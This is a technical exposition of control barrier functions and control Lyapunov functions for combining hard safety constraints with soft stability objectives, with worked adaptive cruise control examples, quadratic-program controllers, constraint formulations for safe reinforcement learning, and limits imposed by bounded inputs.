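# Combining Hard Safety Constraints with Soft Stability Objectives in Control under Uncertain Dynamics

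## The control problem and its basic notions

Control theory studies how to choose the inputs of a system that changes over time, such as the wheel force of a car or the motor torques of a walking robot, so that the system behaves as its designer wants. Designers usually want the system to reach a goal, such as a set speed or an upright posture, while staying out of certain states, such as a collision. These aims can conflict. A common remedy is to make safety a hard constraint, which the controller may not trade off against anything else, and to make reaching the goal a soft constraint, which the controller may miss with a penalty. The problem gets harder when the designer knows the laws of motion only roughly, because a proof that the model is safe may not hold for the real system.

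Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied the problem for a car that follows another car. The hard constraint is that the gap in metres must be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour ("half the speedometer"). The soft objective is to hold the driver's set cruising speed when the gap allows it.

### State, input and feedback

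The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system will move. For the following car, it consists of the speed v and the gap D. The input u is what the controller can set directly, here the force at the wheels. A feedback controller, which machine learning researchers call a policy, is a rule u = k(x) that computes the input from the current state.

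The standard model is

x' = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the prime means rate of change in time. The drift f is what the system does when the input is zero, and g gives the direction and strength with which the input pushes. For a car of mass m, with drag F(v) and a leading car at constant speed v0, the equations are v' = (u − F(v))/m and D' = v0 − v. Drag and the difference in speed belong to f. The factor 1/m belongs to g, and the force does not act on the gap directly at all, only through the speed.

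Theorists also assume that f, g and the feedback are locally Lipschitz, meaning that their values at two nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those states. This ensures that the system follows exactly one trajectory from each starting state.

### Safety as forward invariance

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. In that work, safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. In control, the bad things are states, and the designer specifies the allowed states with a function h. The safe set is where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. For the car, half the speedometer reading in km/h is 1.8v, where v is the speed in metres per second, so h = D − 1.8v. A controller is safe if it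 makes the safe set forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory starting in the set never leaves it.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that some states satisfy the constraint but leave no way to avoid violating it later. For example, a fast car with weak brakes can be at an allowed distance even though no available force will keep it there. In that case, no controller can make the full set of allowed states invariant, so the designer has to choose a smaller set.

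In 1942 Mitio Nagumo found a way to check invariance without computing trajectories. A trajectory can leave the safe set only through its edge, where h = 0, so it is enough to check the states there. The set is forward invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every such state. The recent paper *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* also uses the strict version, h' > 0 on the whole edge, under which a trajectory starting on the edge moves inward at once.

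The theorem requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary of the set. If h = x³ and x' = −1, the derivative h' = 3x²x' is zero at x = 0, so the test passes, yet the system leaves the set x ≥ 0. Solutions must also be unique. The first theorem in Nagumo's original paper, available in English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), assumes only continuous dynamics and guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set for some time. Other solutions from the same state may leave. For example, with x' = 2√|x| and the set x ≤ 0, a system at zero can stay there forever or leave along x = t². Nagumo's further theorem rules this out by adding a Lipschitz-type condition.

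### Stability and Lyapunov functions

Asymptotic stability means that trajectories starting near the goal state stay near it and converge to it. Lyapunov's method proves this without solving the equations of motion, by finding an energy-like function V that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory.

Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a mass on a damped spring, with position x1 and velocity x2, so that x1' = x2 and x2' = −x1 − x2. The function V = (3/2)x1² + x1x2 + x2² has the derivative V' = −(x1² + x2²), which is negative everywhere except at equilibrium, so V decreases to zero and the state converges to equilibrium. The cross term x1x2 keeps V' negative even when the mass pauses at the end of a swing. Mechanical energy, ½(x1² + x2²), falls at the rate x2², which is zero at those moments, so the same argument does not apply to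 it.

### Stabilizability and controllability

A system with an input need not be stable by itself. It is stabilizable if some feedback makes the goal asymptotically stable. Controllability asks for more, namely that some input can steer the system from any state to any other in finite time. Two states are enough to tell these apart:

x1' = x1 + u, x2' = −x2.

Without control, x1 grows without limit, but the feedback u = −2x1 turns its equation into x1' = −x1. The input does not affect x2, which follows x2(0)e^(−t) whatever the controller does. No input can steer x2 to the value 5, so the system is not controllable. It is still stabilizable, because x2 goes to zero on its own. If the second equation were x2' = +x2, x2 would grow as e^t from any nonzero start, and no feedback could stop it.

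Peet, in *Modern Control Systems*, shows that a change of coordinates splits any linear system x' = Ax + Bu into a part the input can steer and a part it cannot, and that the system is stabilizable exactly when the second part is stable by itself. Stabilizability can also be tested without changing coordinates, by checking that the matrix [λI − A, B] has full rank for every complex number λ with nonnegative real part. Controllability requires full rank for every complex λ. In the example, the matrix's second row is (0, λ + 1, 0), which is zero only at λ = −1, a value that matters only for controllability. If x2' = x2 instead, the row is zero at λ = 1 and the system fails both tests.

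A nonlinear system, however, can be controllable even when no continuous feedback stabilizes it. Sontag's example is a shopping cart that can roll forward and turn but cannot slide sideways. The cart is controllable because it can reach every position and heading. But when it stands beside its goal, it must first turn either left or right, and somewhere the feedback has to jump from one choice to the other. A discontinuous feedback can stabilize the cart. Stabilizability therefore does not guarantee the smooth controller that most of the theory assumes.

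### The two inequalities

A control Lyapunov function (CLF) carries Lyapunov's idea over to systems with an input. It is a function V, again zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, for which at every state some input u satisfies

L_fV(x) + L_gV(x)u ≤ −cV(x).

The left side is the expanded form of V'. L_fV is the gradient of V multiplied by f, which gives the rate at which the drift alone changes V. L_gV is the gradient multiplied by g, which gives the rate of change in V per unit of input. The right side is the required rate of decrease, with decay rate c > 0. A controller that satisfies the inequality keeps V at or below V(0)e^(−ct). More general definitions replace cV with another increasing function of V or require only that V' be negative.

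If the input is unlimited, V needs checking only at states where L_gV = 0, since there the input cannot affect V' and the drift alone must make V decrease. Sontag removes the damper from the spring and adds a force u, which gives V' = −x1² + x1x2 + x2² + (x1 + 2x2)u for the same V as before. The force drops out on the line x1 = −2x2, where V' = −5x2², which is negative away from the goal. So V passes the weaker test, V' < 0.

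Artstein's theorem ties such functions to stabilizability. A system of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u has a differentiable CLF, in the sense that some input makes V' negative, if and only if it has a stabilizing feedback that is locally Lipschitz away from the goal. One direction rests on older results that supply a Lyapunov function for any stable system. For the other, Artstein showed that a feedback exists without showing how to write it down. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied a formula. With a = L_fV, b = L_gV and a single input, it is

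k(x) = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, and k(x) = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this into V' = a + bk gives V' = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative away from the goal. The feedback is also continuous at the goal if the input needed to reduce V shrinks to zero as the state approaches the goal. The formula requires a known V, and finding one remains hard.

A control barrier function (CBF) does the corresponding work for safety. It is a function h for which at every state some input satisfies

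L_fh(x) + L_gh(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

Again the left side is the derivative, h', split into the drift's part and the input's part. The right side limits how fast h may fall, with barrier rate α > 0. This limit is loose far inside the safe set, where h is large, and tightens near the edge. At h = 0 the inequality becomes h' ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). This bound tends to zero but never reaches it, so the system can get arbitrarily close to the edge but cannot cross it.

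Some numbers for the car make this concrete. Let m = 1,800 kg and α = 0.5 per second, with the car at 25 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s. The inequality becomes an upper limit on the wheel force:

| Gap D | h = D − 1.8v | Largest force, relative to drag |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m | +2,500 N |
| 50 m | 5 m | −2,500 N |
| 45 m | 0 m | −5,000 N |

At a gap of 60 m the car may still speed up, at 50 m it must brake, and at the edge it must brake at about 2.8 m/s². Suppose the driver has set a target speed of 30 m/s. With V = (v − 30)², which measures only the error in speed, and c = 0.4, the CLF inequality requires a force at least 1,800 N greater than drag. No force satisfies both inequalities at a gap of 50 m, because the car must brake there. Compatibility is the question of whether one input can always satisfy both inequalities.

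Nagumo's theorem imposes no condition inside the set, as *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes. The inequality h' ≥ −αh does, because of how the controller would otherwise behave. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) observe that a rule acting only at the edge is discontinuous and can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Requiring h' ≥ 0 everywhere would be too strict, because a car half a kilometre behind its leader could never move closer. The −αh term avoids both problems. Outside the set, where h is negative, the inequality also forces h to rise, which brings the system back.

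The CBF condition loses little generality if a suitable increasing function α(h) can replace the product αh. Ames, Coogan and colleagues state that if the safe set is closed and bounded and h has a nonzero gradient on its boundary, then h is a CBF on that set whenever some control law keeps the set invariant. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still uses a definition of this general form.

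### What the designer may not know

The designer computes with a nominal model, f̂ and ĝ, while the true system obeys x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d, where d stands for outside disturbances such as wind or a slope in the road. V and h remain computable, since they depend only on the state. Their rates of change do not. Writing out the true derivative of V gives

V' = L_f̂V + L_ĝV u + Δ1 + Δ2u,

where Δ1 is the gradient of V multiplied by (f − f̂) + d, and Δ2 is the gradient multiplied by g − ĝ. The derivative of h gains two terms of the same kind. Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, derived this split for model error in a simulated walking robot. They had to assume that the V designed on the nominal model is a CLF for the true system too, and with a poor enough model that assumption can fail.

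An error in the drift shifts the inequality by an amount that does not depend on the input. An error in g is worse because its effect grows with the input, so a controller that applies a larger input to maintain safety also increases the effect of the error. Schoellig and colleagues, who write in discrete time, combine model error and disturbances in a single term, which is convenient for proofs but hides this difference.

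Suppose the car carries a load and weighs 2,250 kg, while the controller still assumes 1,800 kg. At the edge of the safe set, with a gap of 45 m, the controller brakes with 5,000 N beyond drag and computes h' = 0. The true value is −5 + 1.8 × 5,000/2,250 = −1 m/s, so the car leaves the safe set. A similar error in V' might only have slowed the car's approach to the set speed.

### Origins

Aleksandr Lyapunov founded the method of energy-like functions in the 1890s. Nagumo proved his theorem on invariant sets in 1942, and Bony and Brezis rediscovered it around 1970. Artstein linked CLFs to feedback in 1983, and Sontag published the explicit formula in 1989. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extended barrier functions to systems with inputs, though their condition in effect required h' ≥ 0 throughout. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed this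 condition in their cruise-control paper, using a function B that grows without bound at the edge of the safe set and requiring B' ≤ γ/B for a constant γ > 0. For B = 1/h, this amounts to h' ≥ −γh³. The same paper combined the barrier with a CLF in a quadratic program, a small optimization problem that the controller solves at every instant. The 2016 paper by Ames, Xu and colleagues added the form h' ≥ −α(h), which also makes sense outside the safe set.

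## Writing safety as a hard constraint and stability as a soft one

Before combining the inequalities for h and V, a designer has to decide how strictly each must hold. "The car keeps its distance" can mean on every drive, on at least 95% of drives, or on average over many drives. A controller that meets one of these requirements may fail another badly.

### Every trajectory, most trajectories, or the average

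The strictest version is a pathwise constraint: h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every time t on every trajectory. Forward invariance is a requirement of this kind. A chance constraint requires the same thing only with a stated probability,

P(h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for all t up to T) ≥ 1 − ε,

where T is the length of an episode (one run of the task) and ε is the risk the designer accepts. An average-cost constraint puts a cost on each bad event and limits the expected total per episode to a budget d. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) uses a similar ladder, from constraints with a guarantee, through constraints that hold with probability p, down to constraints that the controller has only an incentive to satisfy. Real designs often mix the levels, for example with hard limits on the inputs and soft ones on the states.

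Suppose a crash ends the episode and the constraint allows an average of 0.05 crashes per episode. Crashes can then occur in 5% of episodes, so a fleet that drives 1,000 episodes a day can crash 50 times a day and still meet the constraint.

If the episode continues after a violation, the cost usually counts unsafe time steps, so its average can exceed the probability of a violation. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Since N is at least 1 in any episode with a violation, P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], and limiting the average to 0.05 unsafe steps keeps the risk of any violation at or below 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound, assigning 1 − ε/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −ε/(T+1) to each safe one. These values sum to N − ε over the T+1 states of an episode, so an expected total of zero or less implies the chance constraint P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε. The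 converse does not hold. A controller that leaves the safe set in 4% of episodes and then stays outside for 50 steps averages 2 unsafe steps per episode, which meets a 5% chance constraint but exceeds the 0.05 limit on the average by a factor of 40.

Discounting weakens a limit on the average cost even further. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error from rewards, the total usually weights a cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. For γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts as 0.99^300, or 0.049, so a controller that crashes at step 300 in every episode meets a discounted budget of 0.05. To restore the guarantee, the designer can shrink the budget from ε to εγ^T, where T is the last step, to account for the low weight of a crash at that step. With ε = 0.05 and 300 steps, the new budget is about 0.0025. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*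 gives an equivalent correction, which makes the policy more cautious.

Averaging over time can mislead in a similar way. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole trajectory is safe with the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over all steps. Every policy that keeps at least 95% of trajectories safe has an average of at least 95%, but some policies with that average keep fewer trajectories safe. For example, a controller that always spends 5 steps of a 100-step episode outside the safe set is safe 95% of the time but has no safe trajectories. Adding a margin to the required average can ensure that whole trajectories are safe with the desired probability up to a chosen horizon.

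A limit on a total can also be pathwise. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If the trip takes 40 kWh on half the days and 56 kWh on the others, a 50 kWh battery covers the average of 48 kWh but runs out on half the days. The suitable constraint, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as a separate problem, keeps the total below the threshold with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this during training too, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as uses in which a learner must not make early mistakes.

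However, pathwise constraints are not always available. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that a hard constraint is the wrong description of safety in a random environment, because the probability of a violation can rarely reach zero. If gusts of any size can occur, however rarely, no controller can keep a drone inside a corridor forever. A pathwise guarantee therefore needs a bound on the disturbances, as well as a model. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as soft, and the main attraction is that the agent can learn about safety from experience without an explicit model. Some of that experience consists of violations. A control barrier function works at the pathwise level, but the designer must know f and g.

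### Which requirement gives way

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) bases the choice between hard and soft constraints on how serious a single violation would be. Hard constraints are needed for collision avoidance, aircraft attitude limits and power grid voltage limits. Soft constraints suit preferences and limits where the system can recover from a violation, such as a small overshoot in speed.

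By that standard, stability should not always be the soft constraint. A walking robot that loses its balance falls, and the fall may break it or injure someone. *Safe Learning in Robotics* counts stability guarantees among the safety constraints.

The car that follows another car shows what is at stake. Keep h = D − 1.8v, which means a headway of at least 1.8 seconds, and set the wanted speed to 22 m/s, so that V = (v − 22)². It is easier here to work with the acceleration a = (u − F(v))/m than with the wheel force u. Take α = c = 1 per second, and put the car at v = 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader that drives at 10 m/s. Then h = 40 − 36 = 4 m. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so h' = −10 − 1.8a, and the CBF condition h' ≥ −4 becomes

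a ≤ −3.33 m/s².

For the Lyapunov function, V = 4 and V' = 2(20 − 22)a = −4a, and the condition V' ≤ −4 becomes

a ≥ 1 m/s².

One of the two has to give way.

Mestres and Cortés (2022), in *Optimization-Based Safe Stabilizing Feedback With Guaranteed Region of Attraction*, set up one optimization that allows either choice. The controller minimises

½|u|² + w · (miss in the soft condition)

subject to the hard condition, where w is a positive weight. If stability is soft, the miss is V' + cV and the hard condition is the CBF inequality. In the mirror-image design, which they call "Stability QP With Safety Penalty", the miss is −h' − αh and the CLF inequality is hard. Both versions have an explicit solution. The controller first computes the input −wL_gV or, in the mirror image, wL_gh, which pushes in the direction that helps the soft condition. If this input breaks the hard condition, the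 controller replaces it with the nearest input that meets the hard condition exactly.

If stability is instead the hard constraint and safety the soft one, the goal is asymptotically stable for any weight w, but the controller can violate the safety condition at a penalty. In the car example, this penalty lowers the acceleration, but the CLF condition keeps it from falling below 1 m/s², whatever the value of w. The car speeds up towards 22 m/s and hits the car in front after about 3.6 seconds.

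The design makes more sense for the walking robot if h encodes something less serious than a fall, such as a comfortable clearance from a wall. But if the robot shares the room with people, a controller that must return to its gait at a fixed rate could walk into someone. A third option is to treat a fall as a forbidden state, for instance with a barrier function that limits torso tilt. Staying upright is then a hard constraint, and the speed at which the robot returns to its normal gait can stay soft. This often fits the purpose better, since a slow recovery does no damage. The hard part is then finding a tilt limit that the robot's motors can enforce.

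### The quadratic program

For the car and many systems like it, safety is the hard requirement. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues gives the standard design. At each instant the controller measures the state x and chooses the input u and the slack δ that minimise

½|u|² + pδ²

subject to

L_fh(x) + L_gh(x)u ≥ −αh(x),

L_fV(x) + L_gV(x)u ≤ −cV(x) + δ.

The first inequality is the CBF condition, unchanged. The second is the CLF condition with its right side raised by δ. The weight p > 0 determines how heavily the objective penalizes slack relative to control effort. Since δ appears only in the second inequality, increasing it cannot relax the first.

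At a fixed state, L_fh, L_gh, L_fV and L_gV are numbers or rows of numbers, so the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The cost is quadratic, which makes the problem a quadratic program (QP). Ames and colleagues mention QP controllers that ran at 200 to 1,000 Hz on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

An older design by Romdlony and Jayawardhana merged safety and stability into a single function and used it in Sontag's formula. When the two conflict, that design provides no feedback, whereas the program above still has a solution.

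Ames and colleagues measure the car's effort by its acceleration, so the program does not penalize the force that cancels drag. If it penalized the total force, it would apply less than the car needs to hold its set speed, and the car would settle below 22 m/s even on an empty road.

The program minimizes ½a² + pδ² with p = 1 and gives the following results at v = 20 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s. The unrelaxed CLF condition requires a ≥ 1 m/s² in every row.

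| Gap D | h | Largest a the CBF condition allows | Chosen a | Slack δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 24 m | +7.78 m/s² | +0.97 m/s² | 0.12 |
| 46 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 40 m | 4 m | −3.33 m/s² | −3.33 m/s² | 17.3 |
| 36 m | 0 m | −5.56 m/s² | −5.56 m/s² | 26.2 |

At a gap of 60 m, the CBF condition is inactive, and the car accelerates almost as hard as the CLF condition requires. It falls slightly short because a little slack adds less to the objective than the last bit of effort would. The two conditions start to conflict at a gap of 47.8 m. Below that, the car takes the largest acceleration that the CBF condition allows, and δ equals the amount by which this violates the CLF condition. At 40 m, for example, the car brakes at 3.33 m/s², which makes V' = +13.3 where the CLF condition requires −4, so δ = 17.3.

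From there the car keeps braking with the CBF condition exactly tight, so h' = −h and h shrinks as 4e^(−t). The speed follows

v(t) = 10 + 15e^(−t/1.8) − 5e^(−t),

which falls to 10.9 m/s after 5 seconds and tends to 10 m/s. The gap tends to 18 m, where h = 0. At this resting point V = (10 − 22)² = 144 and V' = 0, so δ = 144. Raising p does not help, because any acceleration above zero would violate the CBF condition at the edge of the safe set.

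If the leader speeds up or changes lanes, the limit on a rises and the car accelerates towards 22 m/s again. The designer does not have to write separate rules for following and cruising. Ames and colleagues simulated the car starting at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s. The car reached the set speed of 22 m/s while the gap was large enough, then slowed to the leader's speed, and the headway never fell below 1.8 seconds.

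### Why the program has a solution

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) argues that the program is solvable at every state if the input has no limits and L_gh is never zero. When L_gh is not zero, the input can change h' directly, so a large enough input in the right direction satisfies the CBF condition. A large enough δ then satisfies the relaxed CLF condition, whatever that input does to V.

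For the car, L_gh = −1.8/m, which is never zero because the safe distance in h depends on the car's speed. If the barrier were h = D − 10, which only requires a gap of at least 10 m, then h' would be v0 − v, where v0 is the leader's speed. The wheel force does not appear in this expression, so the CBF condition would hold for every force or for none, and in the second case the program would have no solution. Ames and colleagues also describe a way to build a suitable barrier when the input first appears in the second or a higher derivative of h, but the construction assumes unlimited inputs.

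### Why the feedback is Lipschitz

The invariance theorem requires the feedback to be locally Lipschitz, in addition to the program having a solution at every state. Ames and colleagues prove that the feedback given by the program is locally Lipschitz wherever L_gh ≠ 0, provided that f, g, the gradients of V and the barrier, and the cost terms are too.

The proof looks at the coefficients of the unknowns (u, δ) in the two constraints. For the CBF condition they are (L_gh, 0), and for the CLF condition (L_gV, −1). Because of the −1, these two rows can never be parallel. The solution follows one of several explicit formulas, depending on which constraints are tight. When both are, the formula divides by

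|L_gh|²(|L_gV|² + 1/(2p)) − (L_gh · L_gV)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (L_gh · L_gV)² is at most |L_gh|²|L_gV|², so the whole expression is at least |L_gh|²/(2p), which is positive. Each formula is therefore Lipschitz. The program has a unique minimiser at each state, so the formulas agree where their regions meet, and the feedback is continuous.

Without slack, the term 1/(2p) is missing, and the expression reaches zero when L_gh and L_gV are parallel. With two inputs, each constraint allows the inputs on one side of a line, and the best input may lie at the corner where the lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a slight change in the state can move the corner a long way. Mestres and Cortés cite a counterexample in which V and h are compatible everywhere, but the controller that keeps both conditions hard is still not Lipschitz. Slack is therefore useful even to a designer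 who expects no conflict. A very large p reduces this benefit, because 1/(2p) approaches zero and the feedback can become very steep.

The explicit formulas also save computing time. Wong, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form CLF-CBF Controller for Whole-Body Continuum Soft Robot Collision Avoidance*, used them on a flexible arm that bends along its whole length, so that every part of it has to stay clear of obstacles. They cover the arm with spheres and define a barrier b_i for each pair of a sphere and an obstacle. With two segments of 20 spheres and three obstacles, that makes 120 barriers. The formulas handle only one, so the controller merges them into

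b = −(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κb_i).

This b is never larger than the smallest b_i, so b ≥ 0 keeps every sphere clear of every obstacle. It is at most log(120)/κ below the smallest b_i, so a larger κ wastes less space but makes the barrier less smooth. In a benchmark with two constraints, the explicit solution took 4.2 microseconds and a standard solver took 45.5 microseconds.

### What the designer gives up

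The price of the slack is the guarantee of convergence. With δ in place, the controller ensures only V' ≤ −cV + δ. If δ never exceeds some value δ_max, then

V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−ct) + δ_max/c,

and V may stay at δ_max/c for ever. For the car at rest behind its leader, δ/c = 144, which is a permanent speed error of 12 m/s. In this case the error is what the designer wants, since the alternative is a collision.

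Wong and colleagues saw the same outcome on hardware. They placed the target for the arm's tip so close to an obstacle that the arm could not reach the target while keeping a clearance of 5 cm. Their controller brought the arm to rest at the closest safe point. A controller with only the CLF condition reached the target but hit the obstacle on the way. They fixed δ at zero in this run, so the experiment shows more about how their formula resolves a conflict than about the effect of a penalty p.

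Where the two conditions do not conflict, a large p makes the slack δ small. Xu and colleagues show this by comparing the program's solution with any input û that satisfies both conditions without slack. The objective is no larger at the solution than at û, so ½|u|² + pδ² ≤ ½|û|², which gives δ² ≤ |û|²/(2p). For the car at a gap of 60 m, û = 1 m/s² satisfies both conditions, so δ is at most 0.71 for p = 1 and 0.07 for p = 100. The actual values are 0.12 and 0.001.

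Small slack at each state does not guarantee convergence. Mestres and Cortés point out that even when V and h are compatible at every safe state, the system may fail to reach the goal whatever the value of p, because the program can create undesired equilibria where the system stops.

### Barriers that respect limits on the input

So far, the car's braking has had no limit. In the simulation by Ames and colleagues, the acceleration and braking exceeded 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²), which they take as the limit of comfort. The example at 40 m also exceeds this limit, since it requires 3.33 m/s².

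Adding the input limit to the program as another constraint can leave no input that satisfies every constraint. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated such a failure in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*. Their car started 100 m behind a leader travelling at 16 m/s, with braking limited to 0.25 g and α = 0.5. The program always had a solution when the car started at 26 or 28 m/s, but when it started at 30 or 32 m/s, it reached a state where the program had none.

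The remedy of Ames and colleagues is to choose a smaller safe set, from which the allowed braking is always enough. Suppose the leader holds its speed v0 and the car brakes as hard as it may, at b = 2.45 m/s². Ignoring drag, the margin after t seconds is

h(t) = h − (v − v0)t + 1.8bt + ½bt².

The second term is the closing of the gap at the present speeds. The third appears because a slower car needs less headway, and the fourth because braking reduces the closing speed. If v − v0 is at most 1.8b, or 4.4 m/s, the margin grows from the start and the old barrier is good enough. Otherwise the margin first shrinks, reaches its lowest point after (v − v0 − 1.8b)/b seconds, and has by then lost (v − v0 − 1.8b)²/(2b). The new barrier subtracts this loss in advance:

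h_F = D − 1.8v − (v − v0 − 1.8b)²/(2b).

At v = 20 and v0 = 10, the loss is 6.4 m, so the car needs a gap of 36 + 6.4 = 42.4 m. At 40 m, the car satisfies the headway rule, but even with full braking, 2.3 seconds later it will be 2.4 m closer than the rule then allows.

The new barrier never requires more than the brakes can do. Differentiating it gives

h_F' = −(v − v0)(1 + a/b),

which is zero under full braking, a = −b. Full braking therefore always satisfies the CBF condition inside the new safe set, whatever the value of α. The car also starts to brake earlier. At a gap of 50 m and α = 1, the old barrier would still allow it to accelerate at 2.2 m/s², while the new one requires it to brake at 0.6 m/s².

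The required gap depends strongly on what the leader might do. If it can also brake at 0.25 g, the worst case is that it stops as fast as it can, and the car has to be able to stop behind it. Ames and colleagues work out exact formulas for these cases, along with a simpler and more cautious version that requires the full headway for the present speed even after the car has slowed down. At v = 20 and v0 = 10 they give:

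| Leader | Gap needed, exact formula | Gap needed, simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 42.4 m | 56.4 m |
| May brake at 0.25 g | 65.1 m | 97.2 m |

If drag is negligible, the exact formula describes the largest possible safe set, known as the viability kernel. From any state outside it, no use of the brakes can guarantee the headway. Drag helps the car slow down, so leaving it out makes the formula conservative. If the brakes were weaker than 0.25 g, the formula would count some unsafe states as safe. In simulation, both versions satisfied the headway rule and the force limits, and the exact one let the car follow more closely.

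The same idea works for keeping a car in its lane. A typical American lane leaves about 0.9 m on either side of a car. If sideways acceleration may not exceed 0.3 g, a car moving sideways at 1 m/s needs 0.17 m to stop drifting, so it must begin to correct by the time it is 0.73 m from the centre. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues replace the CLF condition in the program with u = −K(x − x_ff) + δ, where −K(x − x_ff) is an ordinary steering law and the slack δ measures how far u departs from it. This type of controller is called a safety filter.

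The stopping distance also helps to explain the failures that Zeng and colleagues found. By the formula for h_F, the car needed 72.7 m at 30 m/s and 85.0 m at 32 m/s, and it had 100 m, so both starts were recoverable with the available brakes. The program failed because the condition h' ≥ −0.5h at some point required more braking than the car had, even though the available braking would have kept h positive. Zeng and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to a barrier rate that is too small. They make the rate adjustable within the program by replacing αh with ωαh and adding a penalty p_ω(ω − 1)² to the cost, which makes the program solvable at every state with h > 0.

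All four runs stayed safe with p_ω = 10^8, but with p_ω = 100 the car that started at 32 m/s left the safe set after about 4 seconds. A small penalty on ω lets h fall quickly, and at h = 0 the product ωαh is zero for every ω, so changing ω can no longer relax the constraint. A program that is feasible now may be infeasible a few seconds later. The barrier h_F prevents this because the designer has worked out the whole braking manoeuvre beforehand.

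Ames and colleagues note that the Lipschitz proof for the program without input limits does not carry over to the program with them. They could derive h_F only because a braking car is simple enough to solve by hand, and they left open how to find such barriers for control systems in general.

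## When stabilizability is enough for both safety and stability

Ames and colleagues had to solve a braking manoeuvre by hand to find their barrier. A designer who already has a stabilizing feedback and a Lyapunov function V for it gets a barrier without that calculation, though often for a small set.

Suppose the goal lies inside the safe set, not on its edge, and the feedback keeps V' ≤ −cV. Take a bounded sublevel set, meaning all states with V(x) ≤ ℓ, and choose ℓ low enough for the set to fit inside the safe set. V only falls along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts in the sublevel set stays there, and it converges to the goal because V tends to zero. The function ℓ − V is a barrier for this smaller set. Its derivative is −V', which is never negative under an input that satisfies the CLF inequality, so any such input satisfies the CBF inequality as well, whatever α is. No conflict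 can arise. (Predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead, often require each plan to end in a set of this kind.)

The best ℓ is the smallest value that V takes on the edge of the safe set. Mestres and Cortés use a planar example with two inputs, x' = x + u, where the unsafe region is a disc of radius 2 around (0, 4) and the goal is the origin. With V = ½(x1² + x2²), the smallest value on the edge is 2, at (0, 2). The sublevel set is therefore the disc of radius 2 around the goal. It leaves out (0, −3), although no unsafe state lies between that point and the goal.

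Sometimes the loss comes only from the shape of V. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) gives the example x' = −x with the safe set from −2 to 1. Every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to 0. But the sublevel sets of V = x²/2 are symmetric, so the largest that fits runs from −1 to 1. This leaves a third of the safe set without a certificate, though a suitable asymmetric function would cover all of it.

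In other cases no function would help, because the system cannot both stay safe and reach the goal from every safe state. A system is safely stabilizable on a safe set if a single feedback law keeps that set invariant and brings every state in it to the goal. Stabilizability guarantees this on some neighbourhood of the goal, but safe stabilizability can fail in several ways on the safe set the designer wants.

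### Limits on the input

The system x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 is stabilizable at x = 0, since u = −2x drives nearby states to 0. But only states with |x| < 1 can reach 0. At |x| = 1 the strongest allowed input only cancels the drift, and beyond that |x| grows whatever the controller does.

If the safe set is |x| ≤ 2, a system that starts at 1.5 leaves it within 0.69 seconds. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, the controller can keep the system safe by holding it at x = 1 forever, but can never bring it to 0 from there. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.9, the controller can both keep the system safe and bring it to 0. At x = 0.9, the input −1 moves the state inward at a speed of 0.1, so V = x² can decay there at a rate of at most 0.22.

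Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, state the two requirements that this example separates. From every safe state, some input must keep the system safe forever, and some input must bring it to the goal. Both requirements are necessary for safe stabilizability, but together they are not sufficient, because the two inputs may differ.

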